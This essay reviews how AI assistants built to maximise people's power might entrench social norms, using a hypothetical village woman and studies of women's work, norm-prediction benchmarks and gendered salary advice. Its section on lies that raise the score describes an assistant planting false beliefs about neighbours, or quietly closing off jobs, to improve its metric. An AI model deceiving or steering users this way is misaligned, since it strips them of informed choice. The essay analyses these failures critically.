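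In Mina's village, an accurate assistant that could always find another approved job for the same effort would keep doing so and never try to change the norm. An observer would struggle to tell it from an assistant that thought the norm could not change.

### Protecting her by closing the door

These figures measure Mina's power on the day she chooses a job. Heitzig and Potham's full objective also counts the power people have later. They expect an assistant with this objective to give someone the means to harm herself only if it believes she most probably won't. Job C is arguably such a means, because Mina has only one life open to her if she takes it and the village shuns her, while after taking job A she can still choose among three.

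For a single person, with the objective's other parameters set to 1, the assistant tries to minimise the sum over time of one divided by her effective number of goals. Suppose it gives equal weight to the day she chooses a job and the time just after, and considers all her goals equally likely. If it does nothing, one divided by her effective number of goals is 1/9 on the day she chooses. Afterwards, it is 1/3 if she takes an approved job, and either 1/3 or 1 with equal probability if she takes a condemned one, so the average over all four jobs is 1/2.

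| What the assistant does | When she chooses | Afterwards | Total (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the chance of shunning to 10% | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Closes jobs C and D to her | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Adds an approved job | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Nothing | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Adds a condemned job | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

When the assistant looks ahead, reducing the risk ranks first. But it would also now rather close jobs C and D than leave them as they are. It would protect Mina's later choices by taking away an earlier one, and the villagers would get the result they wanted without shunning anyone. An assistant that gave the future much less weight would not do this, because closing the jobs scores worst on the day she chooses. Heitzig and Potham leave that weight for the designers to set.

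### Working within the norm

Finding people something they can do without offending anyone is often the quickest way to help. In *Bringing Work Home*, Ho, Jalota and Karandikar (2024) distinguish between changing norms so that women can take existing jobs and changing jobs to fit existing norms. They tried the second with 1,670 households in West Bengal, India, offering month-long, part-time data work to women who were neither working nor looking for work. Fifteen per cent of the women started the job when it was in an office, 29 per cent when they could work at home but not while minding children, and 48 per cent when they could choose their hours and work at home while minding children.

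In a larger experiment in Mumbai, Jalota and Lisa Ho tried to remove every practical reason for women to avoid an office. Jalota's *What prevents Indian housewives from local flexible work opportunities?* describes 35 offices that they set up within five minutes' walk of the women's homes. Only women worked there, and they could bring their children. The study included 3,200 married women. Even so, 56 per cent of those offered work at home started it, compared with 27 per cent of those offered work in an office. Ho reports that wages high enough to double the household's income raised take-up by only 8 percentage points.

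*What Works for Her?* (Jalota and Ho, 2024) also reports a follow-up in which some women could do the job at home but had to visit the office for two minutes a day. This requirement cut take-up by a quarter and accounted for about half the gap in take-up between home and office work. Such a short visit takes little of anyone's time, so the women or their families must have minded something else about it, such as other people seeing a wife go out to work. One woman told the researchers that her husband would let her work outside only "over his dead body". The analysis of the follow-up focuses on 221 women, so the share of the gap explained by the visit is less certain than the gap itself.

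An assistant that offered these women home work would therefore bring far more of them into paid work than one that offered office work, but it might also leave them at home permanently. To test this, Ho and colleagues returned to the women in West Bengal two to three months later with a second, randomly chosen job offer. Among women who had never worked for pay, 19 per cent of those who had received no first offer started an office job. The share was 8 percentage points higher among those whose first offer had been for a more flexible job. Across all the jobs offered in the second round, the increase was about 5 points, which is borderline statistically significant.

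A job offer also made the women's views on gender slightly less traditional, by 0.05 standard deviations, and the whole change came from women who had started out more traditional than average. Their children reported that fathers helped more at home. So work that complied with the norm seems to have weakened it a little.

But the office in West Bengal also employed only women, so working there was a smaller step than taking an ordinary job. An index of the women's say in their households did not change, and in more than 60 per cent of couples the husband still decided whether his wife worked. Since more wives went out to work without gaining any authority, the researchers infer that husbands must have become less opposed to their wives working. That is plausible, but they did not survey husbands in the main experiment. They also did not report what neighbours expected of one another, which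 matters most in judging whether a social norm has weakened.

Women-only transport is another way to work within a norm. For *Women's Mobility and Labor Supply* (2025), Garlick, Field and Vyborny ran a job-matching service in Lahore, Pakistan, and offered a daily ride to and from work in some of the job adverts. Some rides were for women only, and others were also open to men. The 2,653 women in the study received 54,237 adverts that suited them. When no ride was offered, they applied for 1.1 per cent of the jobs. Offering a women-only ride raised this by 1.8 percentage points, and offering a mixed one raised it by 0.5.

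Chance could explain the effect of the mixed rides. It could also explain the difference between the two kinds of ride (p = 0.24), so the evidence that women-only transport works better is weaker than the raw figures suggest. The study counted applications but did not track whether the women got jobs.

It is also unclear whether the vans accommodated a norm. When Garlick and colleagues interviewed 22 women who had been offered women-only rides, over half mentioned safety or harassment and none mentioned propriety. Keeping men out of the van protects a woman from harassment even if nobody cares whom she travels with. If her neighbours care, separate vans could give them a new reason to blame her for taking the ordinary bus. A city relying on such vans would need to watch for that.

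### When a woman's income provokes her husband

Mina has most to fear from her neighbours and relatives, but a married woman may have more to fear from her husband. Economists can explain why he could become either less or more violent if she earns money. An income makes it easier for her to leave him, which gives him a reason to restrain himself. But he may also hit her to reassert his authority or to get hold of the money.

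Studies of women's jobs support both concerns. In a 2009 review of research in low- and middle-income countries, Seema Vyas and Charlotte Watts found that women who were better educated or lived in wealthier households generally experienced less violence. But among the studies that looked at women's own earning and violence in the past year, five linked earning to less violence and six to more. Such comparisons can mislead, because a woman may look for work to escape a violent man.

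In Rachel Heath's 2014 study of Bangladesh, work was associated with more reported domestic violence only among women who had little education or had married young, who would presumably find it hardest to leave. Because women who look for work may differ from those who don't, Andreas Kotsadam and Espen Villanger persuaded 27 companies in Ethiopia to assign jobs at random among qualified female applicants. The job offers raised the women's earnings but had no significant effect on violence by their partners.

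Cash transfers look safer. In a 2018 review of 14 quantitative studies by Ana Maria Buller and her co-authors, 11 studies found that transfers reduced partner violence and only two found mixed or harmful effects overall. But a program that helps on average can still harm some women. In Ecuador, Melissa Hidrobo and Lia Fernald (2013) found that transfers to mothers reduced emotional abuse of women who had gone beyond primary school, but increased it for less educated women who had at least as much schooling as their partners.

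These results suggest that an assistant would be wrong either to assume that every gain in a woman's income will lead to a beating or to ignore the possibility. They are weaker evidence about actions that a community condemns, because a mother who accepts money for her children rarely breaks a norm, and many of the jobs in these studies may have been acceptable locally. An assistant helping a woman with a job her village condemns would have little direct evidence and would need to ask what her own husband is like.

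### Predictions that make themselves true

Suppose an assistant predicts that Mina will keep to jobs A and B, so it sends her only openings for approved work. She takes one. The assistant's records now include another case of a woman complying, which makes it more confident that the next woman will comply. After a few years its predictions may be very accurate, and anyone who checked them against what women did would find nothing wrong.

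Computer scientists call predictions that affect what they predict "performative". Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that an assistant like theirs can't always avoid making them. They suggest counterfactual queries as a possible remedy. In Mina's case, that could mean using the assistant's model to predict what she would do if the assistant had told her about every job.

The goal-based metric makes the loop worse because, with ζ = 2, it squares the chance of attaining each goal. If Mina would take a condemned job half the time when her goal requires it, cutting the risk of shunning to 10 per cent adds 0.56 effective goals. If the assistant thinks she would do so one time in five, it values the same help at 0.09, less than a sixth as much. So even a moderate underestimate of her willingness can make the assistant neglect the norm.

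Mina's own forecast may be no better than the assistant's. Ho, Jalota and Karandikar (2025), in *Learning from Job Offers about Labor Supply Constraints*, asked the women in West Bengal which jobs they would accept before offering them any. Of the 1,250 women who then received offers, 42 per cent said yes to a job but did not start it. After the experiment, the women chose between the offer of another job and a pressure cooker worth about $10. A quarter of the women who had received no earlier offer, and a fifth of those who had, chose the job but did not start it, so they ended up with neither.

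Ho and colleagues think the women had learned more about their husbands and in-laws than about their own abilities, since the improvement came from better-educated women with their own phones, who had the least reason to doubt that they could do the work. If so, a woman can find out whether her family will object by discussing a real job offer with them. An assistant that never shows her jobs that social norms condemn denies her that chance, and it doesn't learn whether her family would object either.

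However, the study can't show how often women make the opposite mistake, because it counted every woman who chose the pressure cooker as having predicted correctly, including any who wrongly believed that their families would say no. Women with that mistaken belief matter most for entrenchment, because they never test it.

The assistant's model could also go wrong through what Heitzig and Potham call "wishful thinking", in which training produces a convenient but inaccurate picture of how people behave. An assistant that stopped expecting the shunning would raise its estimate of Mina's power from 3.17 to 3.58 bits without doing anything for her. Designers therefore have a reason to train and test the model of the village separately from the part of the assistant that is rewarded for raising people's power.

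### Lies that raise the score

An assistant might also improve its score by changing what people believe about each other. Heitzig and Potham say their assistant might give people false beliefs about one another's behaviour when true ones would lower their chances of attaining their goals. They expect this where people acting on accurate expectations would get a worse result than they could reach together.

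The ten women who would gain from job C only if they all took it are in roughly that position. An assistant could tell each of them that the other nine had already decided to apply. If they all believed it, they would all apply, and the lie would have come true by the time anyone checked. If only three believed it, those three would apply alone, and the village would still be ready to shun them.

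Mina's case is worse, because a lie can raise her measured power even if it never becomes true. Suppose that only a justified fear keeps her from condemned jobs, and the assistant tells her that nobody minds any more. She would now take a condemned job whenever her goal required it, so her power on the day she chooses rises from 2.58 to 3.17 bits. That is as much as the entrenching assistant expected from a third approved job. But she would have an even chance of losing her home and wouldn't know it.

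An assistant that gives as much weight to Mina's later power has the opposite incentive. It would prefer jobs C and D closed, and if she were willing to take them, it could get the same result by telling her that the village is sure to shun her. She would then avoid those jobs by choice, and nobody would see that the assistant had taken anything from her.

Heitzig and Potham write that it is unclear whether this kind of manipulation is undesirable, since it happens only when it raises people's aggregate power by their measure. Mina's example suggests that it is undesirable. Her measured power goes up because she takes risks she has not agreed to, and she loses the ability to decide whether job C is worth them.

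The married men in Riyadh also changed their behaviour after learning about each other's views, but what they learned was true. Correcting people's beliefs about what others think can encourage them only if the facts are encouraging. If the neighbours do disapprove of job C, an honest assistant has to say so, even if Mina then gives up on the job and her measured power falls.

Heitzig and Potham propose a penalty for any gap between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what the assistant's own model predicts. This would discourage lying and give the assistant a reason to share what it knows, but it would also make the assistant spread its mistakes. If its model wrongly treated the norm as permanent, it would be penalized until the women of the village believed that too. Even an honest prediction that nobody will ever take job C could help make that true. When the assistant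 shares such predictions, it should therefore say how little it has seen of what happens to women who break the norm.

### Correcting both errors

An assistant can value a more tolerant village properly only if it treats the chance of shunning as something it can change and doesn't conclude from Mina's compliance that she would never use the freedom. One solution is to use two models of her. The assistant would predict the danger she is in from its best guess about what she will do, but decide which help is valuable by assuming that she could take any job her goal required. It would then also treat Asha as able to take jobs that she never will, because she agrees with the norm, and it might waste some effort on them. That seems a smaller mistake than assuming that no one who has complied so far would ever use more freedom.

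Before Mina applies for job C, the assistant can tell her how likely it thinks shunning is, what she might lose, and how sure it is, then leave the decision to her. Heitzig and Potham's assistant would already ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible. In one of their examples, where the person makes a mistake one time in ten, it asks once more before obeying. But asking again only catches slips. If Mina doesn't know that her family would throw her out, she will say yes both times. The assistant also can't rely much on her answer if her aunts are in the room.

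The assistant should keep condemned options on the list it shows Mina. This matters more if it keeps its lists short to avoid overwhelming people, because the jobs nobody has taken are the easiest to drop. However, some of the women in West Bengal shared a smartphone. If Mina's aunts found job C on a shared phone, they might punish her just for reading about it. She should be able to see the condemned jobs without anyone else in the house knowing.

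Giving extra weight to the people with the fewest options directs help to those the norm confines most, but only if the assistant has described their position correctly. The weights don't correct either error. If the assistant believes that a poor widow will never break the norm, it will conclude that making her neighbours more tolerant is worth nothing to her, and no weight can change that. If it ignores sanctions, it will overestimate her options and give her too little priority.

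All of this takes more work than finding another approved job. Somebody has to ask neighbours in private what they would do, find women willing to go together, or arrange a room for Mina in case it goes wrong. An assistant that can only send messages and search for vacancies might have little to offer except job A, even if it models the village perfectly.

### Who decides that a norm is oppressive?

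An assistant that sets out to weaken norms has to choose which ones, and there is a good case for leaving that choice to the villagers, who know things an outsider doesn't. The village may enforce its norm about repaying debts and its norm against job C in the same way, even though the first gives Mina options and the second takes them away. An assistant that weakened the wrong one would do real damage, and the villagers would bear the consequences.

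Scale makes this worse. A missionary or charity worker with firm opinions can upset one district, and people there can argue with her or ask her to leave. A single assistant could be used in thousands of villages, nudging them all towards what its designers considered normal, though nobody there chose those designers. Many people, like Asha, have also thought about their norms and want to keep them, and they could fairly object to an assistant that treated their agreement as a symptom of oppression.

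The people who speak for a community are usually those who have benefited from its norms. Mina had no part in deciding which work was respectable for a woman. If an assistant defers to the village elders on job C, it sides with them against Mina.

Heitzig and Potham's assistant never judges norms, but its designers still have to decide whether to include goals about how other people live. A neighbour might have the goal that no woman in the village ever does job C, and every woman who takes the job reduces his power to attain it. Whether the end of the norm counts as a gain for the village therefore depends partly on whether such goals are included. If the designers leave them out, they have already sided with Mina. They would also have to decide what to do about a mother's goal that her children are safe, which is also about other people.

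An assistant can do a lot for Mina before anyone settles this. It can tell her the truth about the risks, help her open a bank account and find a room she can afford, and help her apply for job C if she asks. She can agree to all of this herself, and it makes her less dependent on her neighbours' goodwill. It doesn't require them to change their minds, so any objection from them would be to her having other options.

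Trying to change what the neighbours do is different, because they are then the people the assistant is trying to influence. It should tell them what it is doing and why, and let them refuse to take part. For example, it could offer to hold an anonymous vote on job C and share the result with everyone. The vote might show that most of the village stopped minding years ago. If most people still mind, Mina will at least know that before she decides whether to apply, and she will still have the room.

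## What language models know about norms and what they advise

To warn Mina about the risks of job C, an assistant has to know the norm, who enforces it and how. Most AI assistants today run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text. Researchers have tested these models much more thoroughly on what people approve of than on what people do to someone who breaks a norm.

### Predicting what Americans find appropriate

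*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' estimates with ratings by 555 Americans of 555 combinations of a behaviour and a situation, such as laughing at a job interview. Each person rated 50 combinations from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5 estimated the average rating for every combination, and its estimates were closer to the averages than any participant's own ratings were. When the researchers repeated the test with newer models in August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7 per cent of participants, GPT-5 better than 97.8 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4 better than 96.0 per cent.

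The comparison favours the models, because they tried to guess the average while the people gave their own opinions. Someone who sees nothing wrong with crying on a bus, but knows that most people disapprove, would count as inaccurate. *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, a follow-up by the same four researchers, removed this advantage by asking 320 people to estimate the American norm too. The six models tested still clearly outperformed the average person.

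However, averaging estimates from different models helped very little because the models made similar mistakes, while averaging people's guesses helped a great deal because their mistakes differed. Combining people's estimates with the models' worked best. A second chatbot might well repeat the first one's error, so Mina would probably learn more by also asking several people she trusts.

### Norms in other countries

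Mina's village is not in the United States. NormAd, an early benchmark for other countries, tested whether models could judge what etiquette is acceptable in situations from 75 countries. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) conclude from this and similar work that naming a country in the prompt doesn't ensure an accurate answer.

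For their own test, they used the survey of 90 societies behind *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*. They asked four models to estimate the average rating each society gave to each of 150 combinations of behaviour and situation. The table shows two correlations between the models' estimates and the survey, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and how large the differences between societies were in those estimates.

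| Model | Telling behaviours apart within a society | Telling societies apart for one behaviour | Estimated differences between societies, as a share of the measured ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.33 | 47% |

The models' answers correctly reflected that people nearly everywhere accept some behaviours more than others. But the answers were inaccurate about which societies are stricter about a particular behaviour, and they made societies look far too similar. They were most accurate on kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write more about how these differ between cultures, and least accurate on ordinary behaviour such as talking.

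Asking in the local language helped a little, but none of the models reproduced the differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either English or Arabic. When the researchers named no society, three models' answers were closest to the ones they gave for the United States, and Claude Opus 4.6's were closest to the ones it gave for Australia. A woman who doesn't say where she lives may therefore get advice based on the norms a model associates with an English-speaking country.

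The benchmark also has weaknesses. Most of the people surveyed were students, and the samples did not represent their countries, though asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its accuracy. The researchers did not test later models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6, although they used them to help write the paper.

Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) found in *Whose Norms?* that people's judgments vary within a country, so even a model with perfect national averages could be wrong about one village.

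Avoiding entrenchment also requires some idea of how norms change. In a supplementary test, Eriksson and colleagues asked four models to estimate norms twenty years earlier, then compared the implied changes with the changes measured between two surveys, for 120 combinations in 26 societies. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the direction of change right 65 per cent of the time, and the other three models between 46 and 52 per cent. Always answering that norms had loosened would have been right 56 per cent of the time. The two surveys reached different kinds of people, so some of the measured change may not be real. Still, three of the four models seem to be poor sources of information about which everyday norms have been changing.

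### Who would react, and how

None of these ratings gives the chance that Mina will lose her home. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026), which Bicchieri co-wrote, comes closer because it covers what happens after a breach. In the study, 871 Americans said how three groups would respond, and how they should respond, to 450 everyday breaches from an existing dataset. The groups were family and close friends, acquaintances and co-workers, and strangers.

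People predicted that family and close friends would do nothing 22 per cent of the time, acquaintances 38 per cent and strangers 60 per cent. They expected direct confrontation mostly from people close to the offender.

The researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and three smaller models that anyone can download. All six predicted sanctions too often, especially gossip and verbal confrontation. They were least accurate at predicting whether strangers would impose any sanction, since people mostly expected strangers to do nothing.

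Models also made different kinds of mistakes about strangers' emotional reactions, which a single accuracy score can hide. Llama 4 Scout, one of the smaller models, caught 96 per cent of the cases in which people expected a hostile reaction, but 31 per cent of its warnings were false alarms. Claude Opus 4.5 caught only 73 per cent of the cases, but 20 per cent of its warnings were false alarms. In Mina's village, a model like Llama 4 Scout would tend to frighten women away from things they could safely do, while one like Claude Opus 4.5 would tend to leave them unprepared for hostile reactions.

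An assistant that exaggerates the chance of punishment can change a person's decision. If job C is worth 60 units more to Mina than job A, it is still worth taking with a 50 per cent chance of losing 100 units. If an assistant told her the chance was 80 per cent, she would turn it down. Rai and colleagues warn that chatbots could help spread a form of pluralistic ignorance in which many people think their communities are more punitive than they are. The married men in Riyadh became more willing to let their wives work after learning that other men minded less than they had thought, and a chatbot that exaggerates punishment would have the opposite effect.

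The study also found that models underestimate how often relatives feel ashamed or guilty themselves. Rai and colleagues point out that such feelings can lead relatives to mediate or make amends. But a family's shame can also lead to violence, as it did with the father in Milan, so a model that misses it could overestimate or underestimate the danger.

This study doesn't test whether a model can predict the sanction that one person faces. It judged answers against what Americans expected to happen in short stories, and those participants may themselves have overestimated punishment. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-4o and four other models stories that already described any sanction. That is an easier task than predicting one. A better test would use real breaches, such as the 1,507 that people recorded in diaries for Molho and her co-authors. Researchers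 could give a model the facts known beforehand, have it estimate how likely each response was, and compare its estimates with what happened. For Mina, they would also need to test whether a model can distinguish how her aunts would react from how other people's aunts would, and whether it indicates when it can't.

### Salary advice that depends on a name

A model's advice can be biased even if it knows the norms well. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) asked models to suggest an opening figure for a salary negotiation. The question described the user and a junior or senior "specialist" job in Denver, in business administration, engineering, law, medicine or social sciences. The models suggested different figures depending on the user's stated sex.

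For *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) ran a much larger test with 86,000 questions. In the first 6,000, users stated whether they were a woman or a man, and men were advised to ask for $2,408 more than women on average. The researchers split the other 80,000 equally among Llama 3.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In these questions, only the candidate's first name and pronouns indicated gender. All four models recommended higher salaries for men than for women with the same qualifications. The gap ranged from $1,594 for Llama 3.3 to $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

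The models also ranked 25 terms that a candidate could negotiate. They ranked remote work, parental leave and flexible hours higher for women, and company shares and relocation help higher for men. The questions included no information about children or what the candidate wanted. The differences in the advice closely matched how 500 Americans rated the terms as fitting the role of breadwinner or carer.

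A woman who gets this advice can still ask for anything, including shares. But if the model puts shares near the bottom of the list, she may never think to ask for them, and she can't see the list a man would have got. The models also gave help with relocation lower priority for women, though it may matter most to a woman who wants to get away from the people who would punish her.

One defence of the models is that they only predict what women want, since women may care more about flexibility on average. Born and colleagues answer that a group average is no guide to the preferences of a woman who has revealed none, and that working conditions and expectations about childcare shape those preferences. They cite research in which the gap between men's and women's stated preferences shrank once people saw how much pay they would lose over time by choosing family-friendly terms.

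I think that answer is right that an assistant shouldn't use Mina's sex to guess her goals. But her sex is evidence of how the neighbours will treat her, and an assistant that ignored it could not warn her that the village condemns job C for women.

### Does backlash justify a lower figure?

That distinction allows a better defence of the salary advice. In experiments that Bowles published with Linda Babcock and Lei Lai in 2007, people evaluating job candidates penalised women more than men for trying to negotiate pay. If employers do the same, a woman who asks for as much as a man runs a greater risk, and asking for less might protect her.

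Whether asking for a higher salary is worth it depends on the size of the risk. Suppose a new job would leave a woman $30,000 a year better off at the lower salary and $40,000 better off at the higher one, and the employer will pay what she asks if it hires her. On average, asking for more is worth it unless it reduces her chance of getting the job by more than a quarter. A woman who can't afford to lose the offer may reasonably ask for less even when the risk is smaller than that.

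The models' advice doesn't look like a careful estimate of that risk. For the same candidates, the gap was ten times as large for one model as for another, so the models can't all have estimated the backlash correctly. Fear of backlash over pay also doesn't explain why the models advised women to rank parental leave so much higher. Born and colleagues could not establish what caused the differences, which might come from the text the models learned from or from later training.

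Even advice that accurately accounts for backlash would help keep it going. If millions of women follow advice to ask for less, employers will get used to that, and a woman who asks for the same as a man will stand out more. Future models may then learn from those lower salaries. If many women asked for more at once, each might run less risk, like the ten women who could take job C. An adviser that talks to a large share of job seekers could help bring that about or prevent it.

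It would be reckless to tell every woman to ask for the higher figure without mentioning backlash. An assistant can instead give women and men the same target, explain the evidence on backlash, and ask how much the candidate could afford to lose. A woman might still choose the lower figure, but she would know that she was giving up pay to avoid a risk.

The experiment does not show how much harm the current advice does, because Born and colleagues did not study whether users follow it. The second part used only names that Americans associate with white people. All the jobs were professional, and the questions were in English.

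### Advice when the sanction may be violence

A bad salary negotiation usually costs money, but a woman who leaves her religion, tells her parents she is gay, or refuses an arranged marriage may risk losing her home or her life. Neither salary study covers advice on such decisions, and their results are a poor guide to it. A model that steers women towards lower salaries might still urge them to leave controlling families, because it learned about the two subjects from different texts.

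People ask chatbots for this kind of help. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, interviewed and observed 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used chatbots daily in 2025. One American business owner said that a chatbot had helped her recognise signs of spiritual abuse and escape a religious cult. Her story shows that such help is possible, but not how often similar advice goes wrong. People badly harmed by such advice might also be less likely to join a study.

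The study also found that participants with unpredictable lives and little support tended to use chatbots for more sensitive matters and reported the largest gains in their sense of agency. People who felt such gains kept using chatbots even after serious errors. The woman who left the cult kept using hers after it said it would make a presentation for investors and then, hours before the meeting, failed to produce it. So the people with the fewest relatives or friends to fall back on, whom a sanction could hurt most, may be the least cautious about a chatbot's advice.

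To test advice in these settings, researchers could vary the country, the family's past behaviour and whether the user has somewhere to go, while keeping the request the same. They could then check whether a model asks about danger before recommending confrontation, and whether it mentions options the family condemns. People who have helped others through such situations would be better judges of the answers than another language model.

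### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study whose first two authors work at Anthropic, looked for harm to users in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. About 60 per cent of them used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe" for three risks:

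- distorted beliefs, for example when the assistant confirms a user's delusion;
- distorted value judgments, when the user leaves it to the assistant to decide what is right or wrong;
- distorted actions, when the user hands over personal decisions, such as what to write to a partner.

Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations. With moderate cases included, about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least one of the three risks, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. Questions about family norms probably fall mostly under relationships and lifestyle or under society and culture. The rate for society and culture was about 5 per cent.

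These rates measure potential harm. The researchers found signs that users had acted on false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Both figures are probably underestimates, since few people return to a chatbot to say that its advice went badly. The ratings were also approximate. Claude Opus 4.5 came within one step of the human rating more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale had only four steps.

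Sharma and colleagues ask whether a person is empowered within her situation, whatever its constraints, so their study doesn't measure how norms affect people's options. By their definition, even a prisoner can be empowered if he understands his circumstances and acts on his own values. If Mina learned the true risk of shunning and took job A because she values her family, they would count no disempowerment, however strict the village was. They would also be unlikely to notice if an assistant showed her only approved jobs, because a transcript doesn't reveal which jobs the assistant left out.

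The study is relevant to sanctions because its first category does cover false beliefs about other people. Distorted beliefs were most often about what other people think or feel. The usual cause was that the assistant agreed too readily with the user, and another was false precision about things nobody could know. An assistant that confidently told Mina her aunts would come round could be making both mistakes. But a rater who sees only the conversation knows nothing about the aunts, and would probably miss a wrong forecast given in a calm and reasonable tone.

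The third category could also mislead if someone used it to judge help for people under strict norms. A woman who repeatedly asks an assistant what to say to her family might appear to be giving up control of her life, but she might also have nobody else she can safely ask.

Users rated conversations with moderate or severe risks more favourably than average. Mina might likewise prefer an assistant that told her not to worry about the village, and rate it well before she found out what her neighbours would do. A company that trained its assistant on such ratings would be rewarding it for reckless advice.
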